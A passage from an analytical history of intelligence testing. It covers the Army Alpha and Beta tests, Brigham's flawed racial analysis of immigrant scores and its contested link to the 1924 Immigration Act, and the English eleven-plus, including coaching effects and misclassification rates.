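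Brigham, whose book used the Army data to rank immigrant groups, agreed with Lippmann about this. He called it ridiculous to say that the average citizen had the mind of a thirteen-year-old, because the Stanford-Binet's norms rested on far fewer people than the Army's did. By his count, the Stanford-Binet's adult norms came from 30 businessmen, 150 unemployed migrants, 150 adolescent delinquents and 50 high-school students.

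Lippmann's argument refutes the claim that the average American was deficient, but he went too far in calling the whole statement nonsense, because the average adult could easily have a mental age of thirteen if scores stop rising at about that age. He also traced the figure to "eighty-two California school children", but these were only the fourteen-year-olds among the roughly 1,000 children Terman had tested.

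Terman replied in December with *The Great Conspiracy* (Terman, 1922), which is mostly sarcasm but contains a serious answer about the norms. Psychologists had since given the Army tests to large groups of unselected schoolchildren, and on every test the average recruit scored below the average fourteen-year-old, so the result did not depend on the Stanford-Binet. Terman added that people who took the Army data at face value wanted to rename the Stanford-Binet's fourteen-year tests "Average Adult". He considered this beside the point, but it would have removed the scandal, because the average recruit would then have been rated close to average.

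His new norms do not explain why grown men did no better than children of fourteen. Schooling is one likely reason. Brigham reports that of every 1,000 native-born white recruits who had started school, only 490 had stayed until the eighth grade, which children usually reach at about thirteen. Many of these men had not done school exercises for ten years, and they were compared with children who did them every day.

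Lippmann and Terman also argued about time limits. Lippmann wrote that the Army had set them so that no more than about 5 per cent of men could finish, and that it could have doubled the number of A men by allowing more time. Terman answered that when 510 men took the test under both regular and double time, their two scores correlated at 0.965. This is good evidence that extra time barely changed the order of the men, and it counts against the common complaint that Alpha penalized slow but careful people. But a correlation can stay high when everybody's score goes up. With double time the average on the practical judgment test rose from 6.3 to 9.9, so more men would have earned an A with the same cut scores. Lippmann wrongly treated finishing the test as the requirement for an A, which took only about 65 per cent of the points, but he was right that the share of A men didn't measure how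 many talented people the country had.

Lippmann and Terman were closer on heredity than their tone suggested. Lippmann denied that anyone had measured inborn intelligence, and Terman conceded that the tests measured "native ability plus other things", in proportions that nobody had settled. Terman believed native ability counted heavily, and he ridiculed the idea that a child's early years in the nursery might matter more. Both thought the tests could help schools group their pupils. When Lippmann warned that testing might stamp children with a permanent sense of inferiority, Terman replied, without offering evidence, that testers did not abuse the tests in this way.

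Arnold-Forster describes the exchange as a public victory for Lippmann. Terman's colleagues regretted his sarcasm, his publishers urged him to withdraw, and he ended his side with a six-sentence letter. The exchange did not harm his career. He became president of the American Psychological Association in 1923, and by the end of the decade his school tests were selling hundreds of thousands of copies a year.

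### Bond on northern and southern recruits

Horace Mann Bond, a Black scholar who directed education at Langston University in Oklahoma, reviewed Brigham's book in *The Crisis* in June 1924. Facing History's *Challenging Racist Assumptions* reprints parts of the review. On Brigham's 0-to-25 scale, white recruits averaged 13.5 and Black recruits 10.4. Bond focused on why Black recruits from northern states scored higher than those from southern states. Brigham's explanation was that the more intelligent had moved north, but Bond thought the cause was the North's far better homes, civic conditions and, above all, schools.

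Bond gave the example of a Texas investigator who had reported that Black children had only 75 per cent of the average intelligence of white children. The comparison left out school spending, which Bond found averaged $87 for each white child and $16 for each Black child in that locality.

Either explanation, or a mixture of the two, could explain the difference between North and South. An investigator could separate them by checking whether migrants had already done better than their neighbours before leaving, and whether the migrants' children scored higher with each year in northern schools. Neither Bond nor Brigham had this evidence, though Brigham's conclusion about race depended on ruling schooling out. Bond accepted the tests themselves, which he called an advance in method, but objected to the inferences that people drew from them about groups.

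### The modern dispute over Beta

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould revived the argument in his bestselling book *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). New Learning Online's *Yerkes' Army Intelligence Tests* quotes his complaint that the average mental age of thirteen continued to influence policy long after people had forgotten where it came from. Gould attacked Beta in particular, arguing that its pictures of tennis nets and phonographs favoured people who knew American life, that the instructions must have left most men confused or terrified, and that the time limits were absurd. He found it "ludicrous" to believe that Beta measured anything deserving the name of intelligence. He also gave the test to 53 of his Harvard students. Most could not finish three of the seven parts, and 58 per cent earned an A, 30 per cent a B and 11 per cent a C.

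Warne and colleagues checked these claims against the Army's records. Gould wrote of "vast numbers" of men scoring zero, but only 2.6 per cent scored below 5 out of 118. The psychologists had shortened the time limits after trials in which Beta proved too easy. Gould attributed the comment about the crowded room at Camp Hancock to the chief tester, but it came from an ordinary commanding officer and was the only unfavourable report among fourteen. He also described many of the men who took Beta as recent immigrants, but only 10 to 12 per cent had been in the country for less than five years. Warne and colleagues accept some of his criticisms. Unlike the men who took Alpha, those who took Beta were not told what the test was for, and some of them took it sitting on the floor.

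They then gave Beta to psychology students at a Utah university that admits nearly all applicants, and 205 students completed it. Because they already disliked Gould's book, they publicly registered their planned analyses before looking at the results. The students averaged 88.7 out of 118 points, equivalent to a C+. Their totals correlated 0.379 with their self-reported scores on the ACT, a college admissions test, and 0.143 with their self-reported college grades. Beta scores thus accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in ACT scores and 2 per cent of the variation in grades. The test's reliability was only 0.489. With a standard deviation of 9.96 points, that gives a standard error of 9.96 × √(1 − 0.489), or about 7 points, so the 95 per cent range around one student's score spans about 28 points.

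Those figures would be poor for a test used to make decisions about students. But students differ from one another much less than draftees did, which lowers both reliability and correlations. The stronger evidence comes from 1918, when Beta correlated 0.811 with Alpha and 0.727 with the Stanford-Binet. Together with the new results, these correlations make Gould's description, "ludicrous", untenable. Beta measured some general ability to solve unfamiliar problems, at least in men who understood what to do.

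Other parts of the replication support less than Warne and colleagues claim. They had predicted that their students would do at least as well as Gould's Harvard students, partly because test scores had risen over the decades. When Gould's students turned out to have done better, Warne and colleagues counted this as further evidence that Beta measures intelligence. They also report that a single general factor explains the scores on the seven parts just as well as a model with a separate factor for the parts that used numerals. This held for their students and for two sets of wartime data, and it is evidence against Gould's suspicion that numerals were a special obstacle. Such an analysis would not detect a broader obstacle. Decades later, one examiner remembered men taking Beta who had never held a pencil. Such a man would probably lose points on all seven parts, which would make the parts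 correlate more strongly and the single factor look more convincing.

### What comparing groups would require

An investigator who compares groups by their average scores has to know that people of equal ability get the same score on average, whichever group they belong to. A test can rank the men within each group well and still fail this condition. The replication could not show whether the tests met it for the men of 1918, because its students could all read English and 89 per cent were white.

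Warne and colleagues offer one wartime comparison. Among white recruits with a fourth-grade education, the foreign-born scored slightly higher than the native-born. They conclude that language was probably not a problem for the least educated. But the two groups had left school for different reasons. By Brigham's figures, only about 75 in 1,000 native-born white recruits had stopped at the fourth grade, so these were probably among the weakest pupils. An immigrant might have stopped there because his village school went no further. The immigrants could therefore have been the more able group and still have lost points because of language.

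Group averages also depended on who took which test. In Brigham's samples, the final score was from Beta for 61 per cent of Black recruits and 25 per cent of white recruits. Individual examinations were meant for the lowest scorers. Black recruits had far more low scores, yet about 3.5 per cent of each group had an individual examination, which suggests that a Black recruit who did badly was less likely to get another chance than a white recruit who did. Warne and colleagues themselves call comparisons between Alpha and Beta "shaky at best". Brigham compared them by converting all the scores to one scale, using the results of the 1,047 white men from English-speaking countries. He applied the same conversion to Black recruits and to immigrants who spoke little English, for whom the relation between the two tests may have been quite different.

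## The Army data and the Immigration Act of 1924

Brigham used the converted scores to argue that immigrants to the United States were becoming less intelligent. In a foreword written in 1922, Yerkes called Brigham's book a service to psychology, to sociology and "above all to our law-makers". But *Scientific Racism and North American Psychology* (Winston, 2020) reports that Yerkes and a colleague had described the Army's data on racial differences as "meagre" in their 1920 account of the tests. Congress passed the Immigration Act in 1924, a year after Brigham's book came out, and later writers have disagreed about whether the tests helped bring about the Act.

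### Scores by years of residence

The Army had recorded how long 11,295 of its foreign-born white recruits had lived in the United States. Their average on Brigham's 0-to-25 scale rose with each longer period of residence. Men who had been in the country for more than twenty years scored as high as native-born white recruits, who averaged 13.77.

| Years in the US | Men | Average score | Took Alpha | Took Beta | Examined individually | Average on Alpha | Average on Beta |
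|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 3,576 | 11.41 | 19% | 68% | 13% | 13.46 | 11.11 |
| 6–10 | 4,287 | 11.74 | 26% | 65% | 9% | 13.57 | 11.29 |
| 11–15 | 1,897 | 12.47 | 41% | 54% | 5% | 13.91 | 11.62 |
| 16–20 | 771 | 13.55 | 66% | 32% | 2% | 14.31 | 12.22 |
| Over 20 | 764 | 13.82 | 73% | 26% | 1% | 14.56 | 11.93 |

The newest arrivals scored 2.4 points lower than the men who had been in the United States longest, or nearly two years of mental age by Brigham's conversion. The Army's statisticians had noticed the pattern and thought that "the more thoroughly Americanized group" might be better adapted to the examination, or that the more intelligent immigrants might be the ones who stayed. They left it to others to decide whether the difference in intelligence was real.

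Brigham considered whether less able immigrants had gone home. Between 1908 and 1917, about a third as many immigrants left as arrived. For departures alone to raise an average of 11.41 to 13.82, the third who left would have needed an average of about 6.6. The lowest average for any country in the book is Poland's 10.74. He was right that departures could explain only a small part of the difference.

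He then had to decide whether the scale underrated newcomers or the newcomers were less able, so he looked at Alpha and Beta separately. Alpha required English, but the Beta tests, he wrote, could not "be considered as educational measures in any sense". If language and schooling explained the rise, Alpha scores should have climbed steeply with years of residence while Beta scores stayed level. Both rose by about 1.1 points, although the Beta average fell slightly in the last group. Brigham concluded that the men differed in native intelligence, and that the apparent rise with length of residence reflected "a gradual deterioration in the class of immigrants" since 1902.

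### Checking the argument against the tables

A gain of about one point on each test cannot produce a gain of 2.4 points overall. The rest comes from a change in which test the men took. In every group the Alpha men averaged at least two points more than the Beta men, and the share who took Alpha rose from 19 to 73 per cent. Suppose the newcomers had kept their averages on each kind of examination (13.46 on Alpha, 11.11 on Beta and 9.99 on the individual ones) but had taken them in the same proportions as the men with over twenty years' residence:

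0.73 × 13.46 + 0.26 × 11.11 + 0.01 × 9.99 ≈ 12.8

If the newcomers had taken each test in the same proportions as the longest-settled men, their average would have been 12.8 instead of 11.4, so roughly 1.4 points of the 2.4-point gap between the groups come from which test the men took. Giving the longest-settled men the newcomers' proportions instead puts the figure at about 1.6.

Which test a man took depended largely, but not entirely, on whether he could read English. Examiners also gave Beta to men who scored low on Alpha, so an abler group would have had fewer men moved to Beta. The immigrants' origins had also changed, with England and Ireland supplying 23 per cent of arrivals between 1887 and 1897 but only 6 per cent between 1913 and 1917. Subtracting the 1.4 points as pure error would therefore be wrong. But Brigham's comparison of Alpha with Beta left those points out, and much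 of that part of the rise probably reflects knowledge of English.

Brigham argued that if the scale was accurate, it made no difference which test a man took. That is true, but he was assuming the accuracy he had set out to establish. For 4,893 men who had taken both tests, the average on the scale was 10.8 when converted from their Alpha scores and 12.2 from their Beta scores. The Army's statisticians attributed the gap to men who had failed Alpha because of their English. Brigham used the gap to estimate how much giving men the wrong test could have affected the results. He supposed that a quarter of the newcomers graded on Alpha should have taken Beta, and found that correcting their scores would raise the newcomers' average by only 0.06 points. The arithmetic is about right, but the correction applies to only one newcomer in twenty. Two-thirds of the newcomers took Beta, and he assumed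 that it had measured them properly.

His prediction that Alpha scores would climb steeply doesn't follow either, because men moved from one test to the other as they learned English. A recent immigrant might score 12 on Beta, a little above the average for newcomers. Some years later he can read English, takes Alpha and scores 13, a little below the newcomers' average on that test. His score has gone up, but his move lowers the average on both tests. A whole group can improve this way while the averages for Alpha and Beta hardly change.

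Beta scores could also have risen because of schooling. The draft took men between 21 and 31, so anyone with more than twenty years' residence had arrived by the age of about ten, and anyone with sixteen years or more by about fifteen. The newest group had arrived at about sixteen or older. Brigham was therefore comparing men who had grown up in America with men who had come as young adults. The largest increase in his table, 1.08 points, is between the men with 11 to 15 years' residence, some of whom had come as adults, and those with 16 to 20 years, all of whom had come as children or young teenagers. He noticed that the longest-settled men had been in the country since childhood but did not pursue the point. American schools would have given boys practice with pencils, timed exercises and following a teacher's demonstration, all of which Beta required. Later in the book Brigham conceded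 that no psychologist would deny that existing tests measured educational opportunity "to some extent".

Brigham was also inconsistent about what the tests were supposed to measure. At one point he accepted a definition of intelligence as whatever produced consistent scores across the Army's examinations, including a man's adjustment to the test. If the tests favoured people used to American ways, he wrote, so much the better, since "this is America". A few pages later he wrote that "we must assume that we are measuring native or inborn intelligence". A test of adjustment to America might help an immigration official, but the official could infer little from a man's low score about his children, who would grow up there. Brigham's warnings about the future of the American population depended on the scores reflecting something hereditary.

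He could have tested his conclusion more fairly by comparing Italians who had arrived as children with those who had arrived as adults. The Army's published tables did not divide the men by both country and length of residence, and he thought that doing so would make the groups too small. The 129 Belgians were too few to divide, but the sample also included 4,009 Italians and 2,340 men born in Russia.

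### From countries to "races"

Brigham next tried to explain why the immigrants had, as he believed, deteriorated. Average scores differed widely by country of birth: 14.87 for England, 13.88 for Germany, 11.34 for Russia and 11.01 for Italy. His explanation drew on Madison Grant, a lawyer and eugenicist whose book *The Passing of the Great Race* (1916) divided Europeans into a superior "Nordic" race and two others, the "Alpine" and the "Mediterranean". Charles W. Gould, who had argued in print for "pure-bred races", also influenced Brigham. Gould suggested and sponsored the study, and Brigham described him as mainly responsible for the whole work.

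The Army had not classified anyone as Nordic, Alpine or Mediterranean, so Brigham estimated how much of each "blood" every country contained, apologizing for being a novice in anthropology. He put Italy at 5 per cent Nordic, 25 per cent Alpine and 70 per cent Mediterranean. He divided the Italian scores among the three races in those proportions, did the same for the other countries, and added up the results. The Nordic group averaged 13.28, the Alpine 11.67 and the Mediterranean 11.43.

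This procedure cannot detect a racial difference. Every Italian's score counted as 5 per cent Nordic, whatever his appearance or ancestry. The "Nordic" average is only an average of countries, weighted towards those Brigham had labelled Nordic. Better schools in those countries, or earlier emigration from them, would have produced the same result.

Brigham tried to rule out the effect of language by removing the men from English-speaking countries. The remaining Nordics still averaged 12.97, well ahead of the other two groups. But many Germans and Scandinavians had come earlier than most Italians and Russians, so they had had more time to learn English. Germany's share of immigration fell from 18.7 per cent in 1887–97 to 2.5 per cent in 1913–17. Brigham had no table that combined country and length of residence, so he could not tell whether the Nordics scored higher because they were Nordic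 or because they had arrived earlier.

Brigham himself cited a study in which a researcher named Murdoch tested 500 Jewish children at one New York school and 500 American children at another. The two groups did about equally well. Brigham objected that the American children came from a poor neighbourhood and were not typical of the country. He assumed that at least half of his Russian-born recruits were Jewish, and he took their low average as tending to disprove the "popular belief" that Jews were highly intelligent. A simpler explanation for the two results is that the children were growing up in New York, while many of the recruits had not grown up there.

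The racial theory also explained little of the decline. By Brigham's estimate, the Nordic share of immigration had fallen from at most 45 per cent to 20 per cent. Nordics scored about 1.7 points higher than the others, so a fall of 25 percentage points would account for only about 0.4 points of the 2.4-point decline. The timing did not fit the theory either, since the sources of immigration changed most sharply in the 1890s but the scores fell mainly among men who arrived after 1902. Brigham admitted that race could not account for the whole decline and concluded that each race must also have been sending "lower and lower representatives". His only evidence for this was the decline itself. Age at arrival would explain the timing without that assumption.

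Brigham acknowledged that 3,576 recruits represented more than three million people who had arrived between 1913 and 1917, and said his conclusion held only if those recruits were typical. By the last page he had dropped the condition and presented the decline of American intelligence as one of the "plain, if somewhat ugly, facts". He wanted immigration to be "not only restrictive but highly selective", and considered it still more important to stop "defective strains" already in the country from having children.

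### The quotas of 1921 and 1924

Congress had begun to limit immigration by nationality before Brigham wrote. The Emergency Quota Act of 1921 gave each nationality an annual quota equal to 3 per cent of its foreign-born residents in the 1910 census, up to a total of 357,803 (Yuill, 2021, *America must remain American*). The Senate passed the bill by 78 votes to 1. Yuill attributes the Act to fear of political radicalism after the Bolshevik Revolution and to an influx of workers from Europe after the war.

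That law was due to expire in June 1924. Its replacement reduced the quota to 2 per cent and based it on the 1890 census. The change of census mattered more than the change of percentage. Two countries that each had a million emigrants living in the United States in 1910 would both have had quotas of 30,000 under the 1921 law. If one had already had a million there in 1890 and the other only 100,000, the new law would have cut the first country's quota to 20,000 and the second's to 2,000. Most immigrants before 1890 had come from northern and western Europe, so the heaviest cuts fell on southern and eastern Europe. The Act also barred the Japanese and other peoples whom the law classed as Asian.

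The Act's sponsor in the House was Albert Johnson, a Republican from Washington state whom Yuill describes as a crude racialist and antisemite. Yuill credits its passage more to David Reed, a comparatively liberal Republican senator who disliked talk of racial superiority. Trade unions, worried about wages, had wanted to stop immigration altogether. According to Yuill, liberals argued for racial categories as an alternative to a complete ban, and the Act still treated southern and eastern Europeans as potential Americans while excluding Asians permanently. Most historians emphasize the committed racialists more than Yuill does.

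### Whether the tests influenced Congress

Brigham's complaints about immigration fitted the new law quite well. He had objected that the 1921 quotas would, by his estimate, admit an immigrant stream only about 35 per cent Nordic, and basing quotas on the 1890 census was bound to raise that share. Two later critics of intelligence testing saw more than a coincidence. Kamin (1974) devoted a chapter of *The Science and Politics of I.Q* to psychology and the immigrant. In a passage from *The Mismeasure of Man*, reprinted by New Learning Online, Stephen Jay Gould wrote that the debates in Congress "frequently invoked the army data" and that the harsh quotas against supposedly inferior nations might never have been considered without the data and the propaganda of eugenicists.

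The psychologists Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein examined the legislative record of the Immigration Act of 1924 and published their findings in *American Psychologist* in 1983. The economics website Econlib quotes them at length. The Act does not mention intelligence tests. Test results for immigrants came up briefly in committee hearings, where members mostly ignored or criticized them. In more than 600 pages of floor debate, the results came up once, and nobody answered the criticism that followed. The committees did not call Goddard, Terman, Yerkes or any other leading tester to testify.

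Samelson, who had written about the dispute over Goddard's figures, made a similar objection when he reviewed Gould's book for *Science*. Davis attacks the book in *Neo-Lysenkoism, IQ, and the press*, where he reports Samelson's points that no psychologist testified and that three reports by the House immigration committee never mention the tests. Davis is partisan, but his summary agrees with Snyderman and Herrnstein's count of one mention in 600 pages. Gould was wrong to write "frequently".

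His claim about the effect of the tests is harder to refute, because politicians can be influenced by things they don't cite. If no psychologist testified, somebody else presumably brought the test results into the hearings, which suggests that the figures had reached people interested in immigration policy. Several leading testers, including Yerkes, Terman, Goddard and Brigham, belonged to the American Eugenics Society, according to Winston. Newspapers and magazines had also widely reported the average mental age of thirteen. A congressman could easily have picked up the idea that science had shown the new immigrants to be inferior without reading Brigham's book.

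Snyderman and Herrnstein suggested that the tests would have been awkward for supporters of the Act because the scores of different nationalities overlapped so much. This argument is less convincing than their count. Brigham himself reported that 14 per cent of the Italians and 19 per cent of the Russians scored above the average native-born white recruit, and the overlap did not trouble him. He wrote that all countries sent some exceptional people, but "some send fewer than others". It is not obvious why a politician would have found the overlap more embarrassing than Brigham did.

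The better argument against a large effect is that the restriction movement was much older than the tests. Three Harvard graduates founded the Immigration Restriction League in 1894. Grant published his racial theory before the Army tested anyone, and as Winston points out, he did not need psychologists' data because he thought the history of the Nordics was evidence enough. Brigham took the theory from Grant and the idea for the study from Charles Gould. To that extent, the restriction movement influenced the interpretation of the scores. Nationality quotas also had overwhelming support by 1921, for reasons that had little to do with intelligence.

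The tests might still have helped to persuade Congress to switch from the 1910 census to the 1890 census. Brigham's scores didn't clearly support 1890, since immigrants who arrived as late as 1902 had done nearly as well as native-born men. But Congress could not have used the 1900 census, which would have matched the scores more closely, because according to Yuill it lacked the necessary information on national origins. The Army data can have had nothing to do with the Act's most absolute restriction, the exclusion of the Japanese, because Brigham's tables by country of birth contain no Japanese recruits.

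Most plausibly, the scores gave some scientific respectability to a policy that its supporters already wanted. Gould's stronger claim would need support from letters or committee papers showing that members chose the 1890 census because of the tests. The official record offers very little evidence that they did, though it can't exclude the possibility on its own.

### Boas's criticism and Brigham's retraction

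Some of Brigham's contemporaries saw what was wrong with his argument. Bond, in a review published the same year as the Act and excerpted by Facing History, complained that the tests had in many cases "degenerated into funds for propaganda". He urged every Black student to learn how the tests worked so they could answer the propaganda.

Franz Boas, an anthropologist at Columbia University, attacked the conclusion about immigrants in the magazine *Current History* a few years after the Act, and the Jewish news agency JTA printed long extracts. He argued that Italian families who had lived in America for twenty years were thoroughly assimilated, especially the younger members, who had adopted the language and many of the habits. Recent immigrants, he said, were in a strange environment, and the tests were based on experience of American city life. He concluded that the rise in scores reflected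 "the gradual process of assimilation" and had nothing to do with hereditary intelligence.

Boas's explanation is better. It fits the large effect of the choice of test, the rise in scores on Beta as well as Alpha, and the jump among men who had arrived young. He was slightly unfair to Brigham on one detail, since Brigham had not compared earlier and later Italians. The data also did not justify Boas's denial that heredity played any part. A change in the immigrants' abilities could have contributed to the remaining point or so, and only a comparison of similar people who had arrived at different ages could have shown how much.

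Boas also objected more generally to Brigham's reasoning about race. He accepted that family lines differ in mind as well as body. But he argued that each European nation contains many family lines, many of them similar or identical to lines in other nations, so differences between families are no reason to expect the same differences between nationalities. He also thought that an organic cause was easy to recognize in extreme mental abnormality, but that no test could separate it from the effects of experience in normal people.

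Winston writes that Brigham "quietly repudiated his conclusions" in 1930, seven years after his book appeared. According to Davis, Brigham, like Goddard and Terman, admitted that he had overestimated how well the tests could detect innate differences and underestimated the influence of cultural background. The Army's statisticians had already raised the possibility of a cultural effect in their official report of 1921. By 1930 the Act had been in force for six years. Yuill reckons that race remained the most important foundation of American citizenship for more than forty years after the Act.

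## The eleven-plus examination in England and Wales

In England and Wales after the Second World War, a child's own marks in the eleven-plus largely decided which secondary school he or she went to. By contrast, no immigrant's entry to America had depended on his own score in the Army tests, whatever their influence on the Immigration Act. Pupils at state primary schools took the eleven-plus in their last year, usually at ten or eleven. The highest scorers went to grammar schools, which led to the universities and the professions. Most of the others went to secondary modern schools, and a few to technical schools. In the 1950s about 600,000 children a year reached the age of transfer to secondary school.

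### Three kinds of school

In the 1930s most children stayed in elementary schools until they left at fourteen. Secondary schools charged fees but gave free places to some children who did well in a scholarship examination. The history website Education in the UK reports that in 1934 only 119 in every 1,000 elementary pupils in England had the chance of a secondary place at eleven, while the parents of nearly half of secondary pupils paid full fees. Teachers' organizations and the labour movement wanted secondary education for everyone, and many of them favoured "multilateral" schools, each offering several courses. *Development of selective and comprehensive education* (Coryton, 2023) recounts that a conference of assistant masters unanimously called for such schools in 1925.

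The government's advisory committee, under Will Spens, recommended separate schools instead. The chapter on mental development in its *Spens Report* (1938) drew on a memorandum by Cyril Burt, who had become psychologist to the London County Council in 1913. According to *Cyril Burt in the History of Eugenics at UCL*, he succeeded Spearman as head of psychology at University College London in 1932. Spearman had at first left open what the general factor was. In a radio talk published in 1933, Burt defined intelligence as "inborn, all-round intellectual ability" and said that psychologists could measure it "with accuracy and ease". The Spens committee adopted nearly the same definition and accepted that psychologists could usually predict a child's ultimate level of intelligence at a very early age.

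The committee based its case for separate schools partly on how the gap between children grows with age. If the ratio of mental age to actual age stays constant, a four-year-old who is one year behind will be two years behind at eight and nearly three at eleven. The committee thought that by eleven children needed different types of education, not just different classes. But a widening gap doesn't by itself require separate schools, since children who differ a great deal can follow different courses in the same building. Separate schools also require a boundary somewhere in a continuous range. The committee acknowledged this problem elsewhere in the report, where it called the existing line between grammar and modern pupils "always artificial and often mistaken".

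A second committee, under Sir Cyril Norwood, described three kinds of pupil in *The Norwood Report* (1943). The first was interested in learning for its own sake, the second had a bent for applied science or applied art, and the third dealt "more easily with concrete things than with ideas". These matched the three kinds of school that already existed. The committee thought it unnecessary to ask whether the three kinds of pupil were psychologically distinct.

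Norwood's committee wanted primary teachers' judgement to count most, with intelligence tests as an optional supplement. It also wanted teachers to review every child's placement at about thirteen. An earlier official report, *Hadow* (1924), had also recommended using the tests only as supplements and treating IQs with caution.

The Education Act of 1944 gave every child a right to free secondary education. It required local authorities to provide for pupils' "different ages, abilities, and aptitudes", but the three types of school and the test came from officials, not from the Act. The Ministry of Education's *The Nation's Schools* (1945) set out the three types, and Labour Party members were so angry that the minister, Ellen Wilkinson, withdrew it. Her officials kept pressing for the policy, and the ministry restated it in 1947.

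Technical schools were expensive and few opened, so in most places the choice was between grammar schools and secondary moderns. In a Hertfordshire survey of 1952, more than half of parents wanted a grammar school for their children and only 16 per cent wanted a secondary modern. Because so many parents would be disappointed, authorities probably found marks on a standard paper easier to defend than a teacher's opinion.

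### The papers and the pass mark

History Workshop's *Secondary modern* describes the usual examination as three papers: mathematics, English and a form of IQ test. Lister's (1956) Durham master's thesis, *The effect of practice and coaching on the performance in intelligence tests*, explains how one authority combined them. About 3,000 children took standardized tests of English, arithmetic and intelligence in December 1954. The top third took a second set of papers in March, including another intelligence test. The two intelligence tests together made up a third of the final mark. A junior minister could therefore tell Parliament that authorities did not rely "solely or mainly" on intelligence tests (Hansard, 1957).

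Authorities ranked the children and filled the grammar school places they had, so the number of places set the pass mark. Lister's authority had about 150 places for 1,426 boys, so roughly the top 10 per cent passed. According to Education in the UK, grammar schools had room for 64 per cent of children in Merionethshire, in rural Wales, but only 8 per cent in Gateshead, in the industrial north-east of England. If both had selected by IQ alone, and their children had matched the national norms, the cut score would have been about 95 in Merionethshire and 121 in Gateshead, so a child with an IQ of 110 would have passed in Merionethshire and failed in Gateshead. Many authorities also had far more grammar places for boys than for girls, so a girl could fail with a mark that would have earned a boy a place.

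An IQ of 110 meant the same thing in both counties as a comparison with other children, but whether the child was judged suited to a grammar school depended on the county. Norwood's committee had described the grammar-school pupil as having a particular kind of mind, and it is hard to believe that eight times as many children in Merionethshire had one.

### Coaching

Early in 1952 Philip Vernon, professor of educational psychology at the University of London's Institute of Education, wrote in the *Times Educational Supplement* that coaching could raise an IQ by about 14 points. That would take a child from 101, barely above average, to 115, a fairly typical pass mark. If the intelligence paper measured something inborn, a few lessons in how to do it should have made little difference. One MP said in a question to the House that experts had at first told authorities that coaching was not possible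 (Hansard, 1952).

Vernon had surveyed more than forty studies. He concluded that a single practice test, with no explanation of the answers, added 4 or 5 points and that four or five practice tests added about 10. Coaching added more. Researchers at the National Foundation for Educational Research, which supplied selection tests to local authorities, objected that many of the studies were badly designed or irrelevant. Some involved a handful of American undergraduates coached in the Army's Alpha test. The Foundation had an interest in the answer, but the objection was reasonable, and several researchers then ran experiments on English schoolchildren. Lister collected their results and added his own. The table gives the average gain in IQ points.

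| Experiment | Children | Neither practice nor coaching | Practice tests only | Coaching only | Coaching and practice tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Foundation | 1,214 | 2½–3 | about 6 | 5–6 | |
| Manchester | 548 | 4½ | 11 | 6.3 | |
| Southampton | 684 | 1.7–2.4 | 4.5–5.5 | | 8.9–9.8 |
| Lister | 170 boys | 2¾ | 5¾ | | 8¾ |

(Lister added together the gains on two tests, so his figures here are half the totals.)

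Children who had no preparation still gained a little from being tested twice. Coaching with practice tests added another 6 or 7 points, and the National Foundation found that three hours of coaching raised scores as much as nine. In 1954 Vernon lowered his estimate to 8 or 9 points, but he expected about 17 per cent of children to gain 14 or more, and a few points mattered a great deal to children near the pass line. Lister, whose boys were all near or above that line, calculated that practice and coaching beforehand would have changed who got about 15 per cent of the grammar school places, to the extent that IQ decided them.

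When an MP raised Vernon's claim in Parliament, the education minister, Florence Horsbrugh, replied that she would leave the matter to local authorities (Hansard, *Intelligence tests*). Her ministry later suggested to those who asked that schools might give limited practice and coaching. Wiltshire gave every candidate three lessons and a practice test, and Southampton coached its whole age group. Between 1952 and 1955, the average IQ on Southampton's first test rose from 101.5 to 104 for boys and from 103.8 to 106 for girls. Lister took this as a sign that the children were getting used to tests, which is much more likely than a real rise in intelligence of that size in three years.

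The eleven-plus shows two effects that social scientists later described in general terms. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it for control (*Goodhart's law*). In the same decade, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator and distort the activity it is meant to monitor (*Campbell's law*). On the eleven-plus, a score of 115 was weaker evidence of ability if some children had practised for the examination and others had not, and critics complained that primary schools were reshaping their classes and lessons around it.

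Preparation does not always make a test worse. If everybody's score rises by 9 points, the ranking stays the same. In the 1951 Southampton experiment, scores became more valid after practice and coaching, perhaps because unfamiliar questions frightened or confused fewer children. Most of the damage came from unequal preparation. Giving every child a few practice tests was a sensible remedy, but an imperfect one because children varied widely in how much they gained.

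### How many children went to the wrong school

Even with equal preparation, many children near the line would have ended up on the wrong side of it. Suppose a district has grammar places for 200 children in every 1,000 and uses a test with a reliability of 0.95. On the IQ scale, the cut score is about 113 and the standard error is 15 × √0.05, or 3.35 points. Near the cut score there are about 19 children for each point on the scale. If we count downward errors as zero, the average upward error is 0.4 of a standard error. The number of children who get over the line by luck is therefore about

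19 × 0.4 × 3.35 ≈ 25

Because the number of places is fixed, these children displace 25 others. Even with an excellent test, one grammar school place in eight has gone to the wrong child, judging only by the children's own typical scores.

The eleven-plus needed to predict how children would get on at school over the next five or seven years. Even if the order of merit at eleven had a very high correlation with later performance, 0.90, about 50 children in 1,000 would wrongly get into grammar school and another 50 would wrongly miss out, a total of 10 per cent of the age group.

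In *Admission to grammar schools*, the National Foundation's study of how selection worked in practice, Yates and Pidgeon (1957) also concluded that authorities were sending at least 10 per cent of children, around 60,000 a year, to the wrong type of school. They saw no serious possibility of improving the methods much further and considered comprehensive or multilateral schools desirable. Their conclusions carried weight because the Foundation made the tests.

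Whether the 10 per cent looks good or bad depends on the comparison. Drawing lots for the 200 places would misplace 32 per cent of children, so by that standard the examination did well. But the 50 wrongly rejected children are a quarter of the 200 who should have had places. The figure also takes the number of local places as given. A child correctly rejected by Gateshead's standard might clearly have qualified for grammar school in Merionethshire.

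FFT Education Datalab's *What does North Yorkshire tell us about how reliable the 11-plus is* (2017) compares two 50-minute verbal reasoning tests that applicants to one grammar school, Ermysted's, took a week apart. The scores correlated at 0.89. Only 85 children were among the top 107 on both tests, so a school that admitted the top 107 on one test alone would have given about a fifth of its places to different children a week later. Ermysted's counts each child's better score.

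Measurement error was a worse problem in Northern Ireland's test. Tes, the education newspaper, reported on a study by John Gardner which found that only 18 marks out of 150 separated the top grade from the bottom one, while the normal statistical error was 20 marks. Gardner warned that the test could have misclassified 12,500 of 17,600 pupils. That figure is better read as the number of pupils whose grades were in doubt than the number who got the wrong grade, but the test was still too imprecise to sort pupils into six grades.

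The government answered that such mistakes need not be permanent. In another exchange in Hansard (1957), the junior minister Edward Boyle said that selection at eleven was difficult only if people thought of it as final, and pointed to later transfers and a wider range of courses in each school. Norwood's committee had wanted a general review at thirteen for the same reason. Without one, nobody was likely to move a child unless he was conspicuously misplaced.

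### Whether the tests helped poor children

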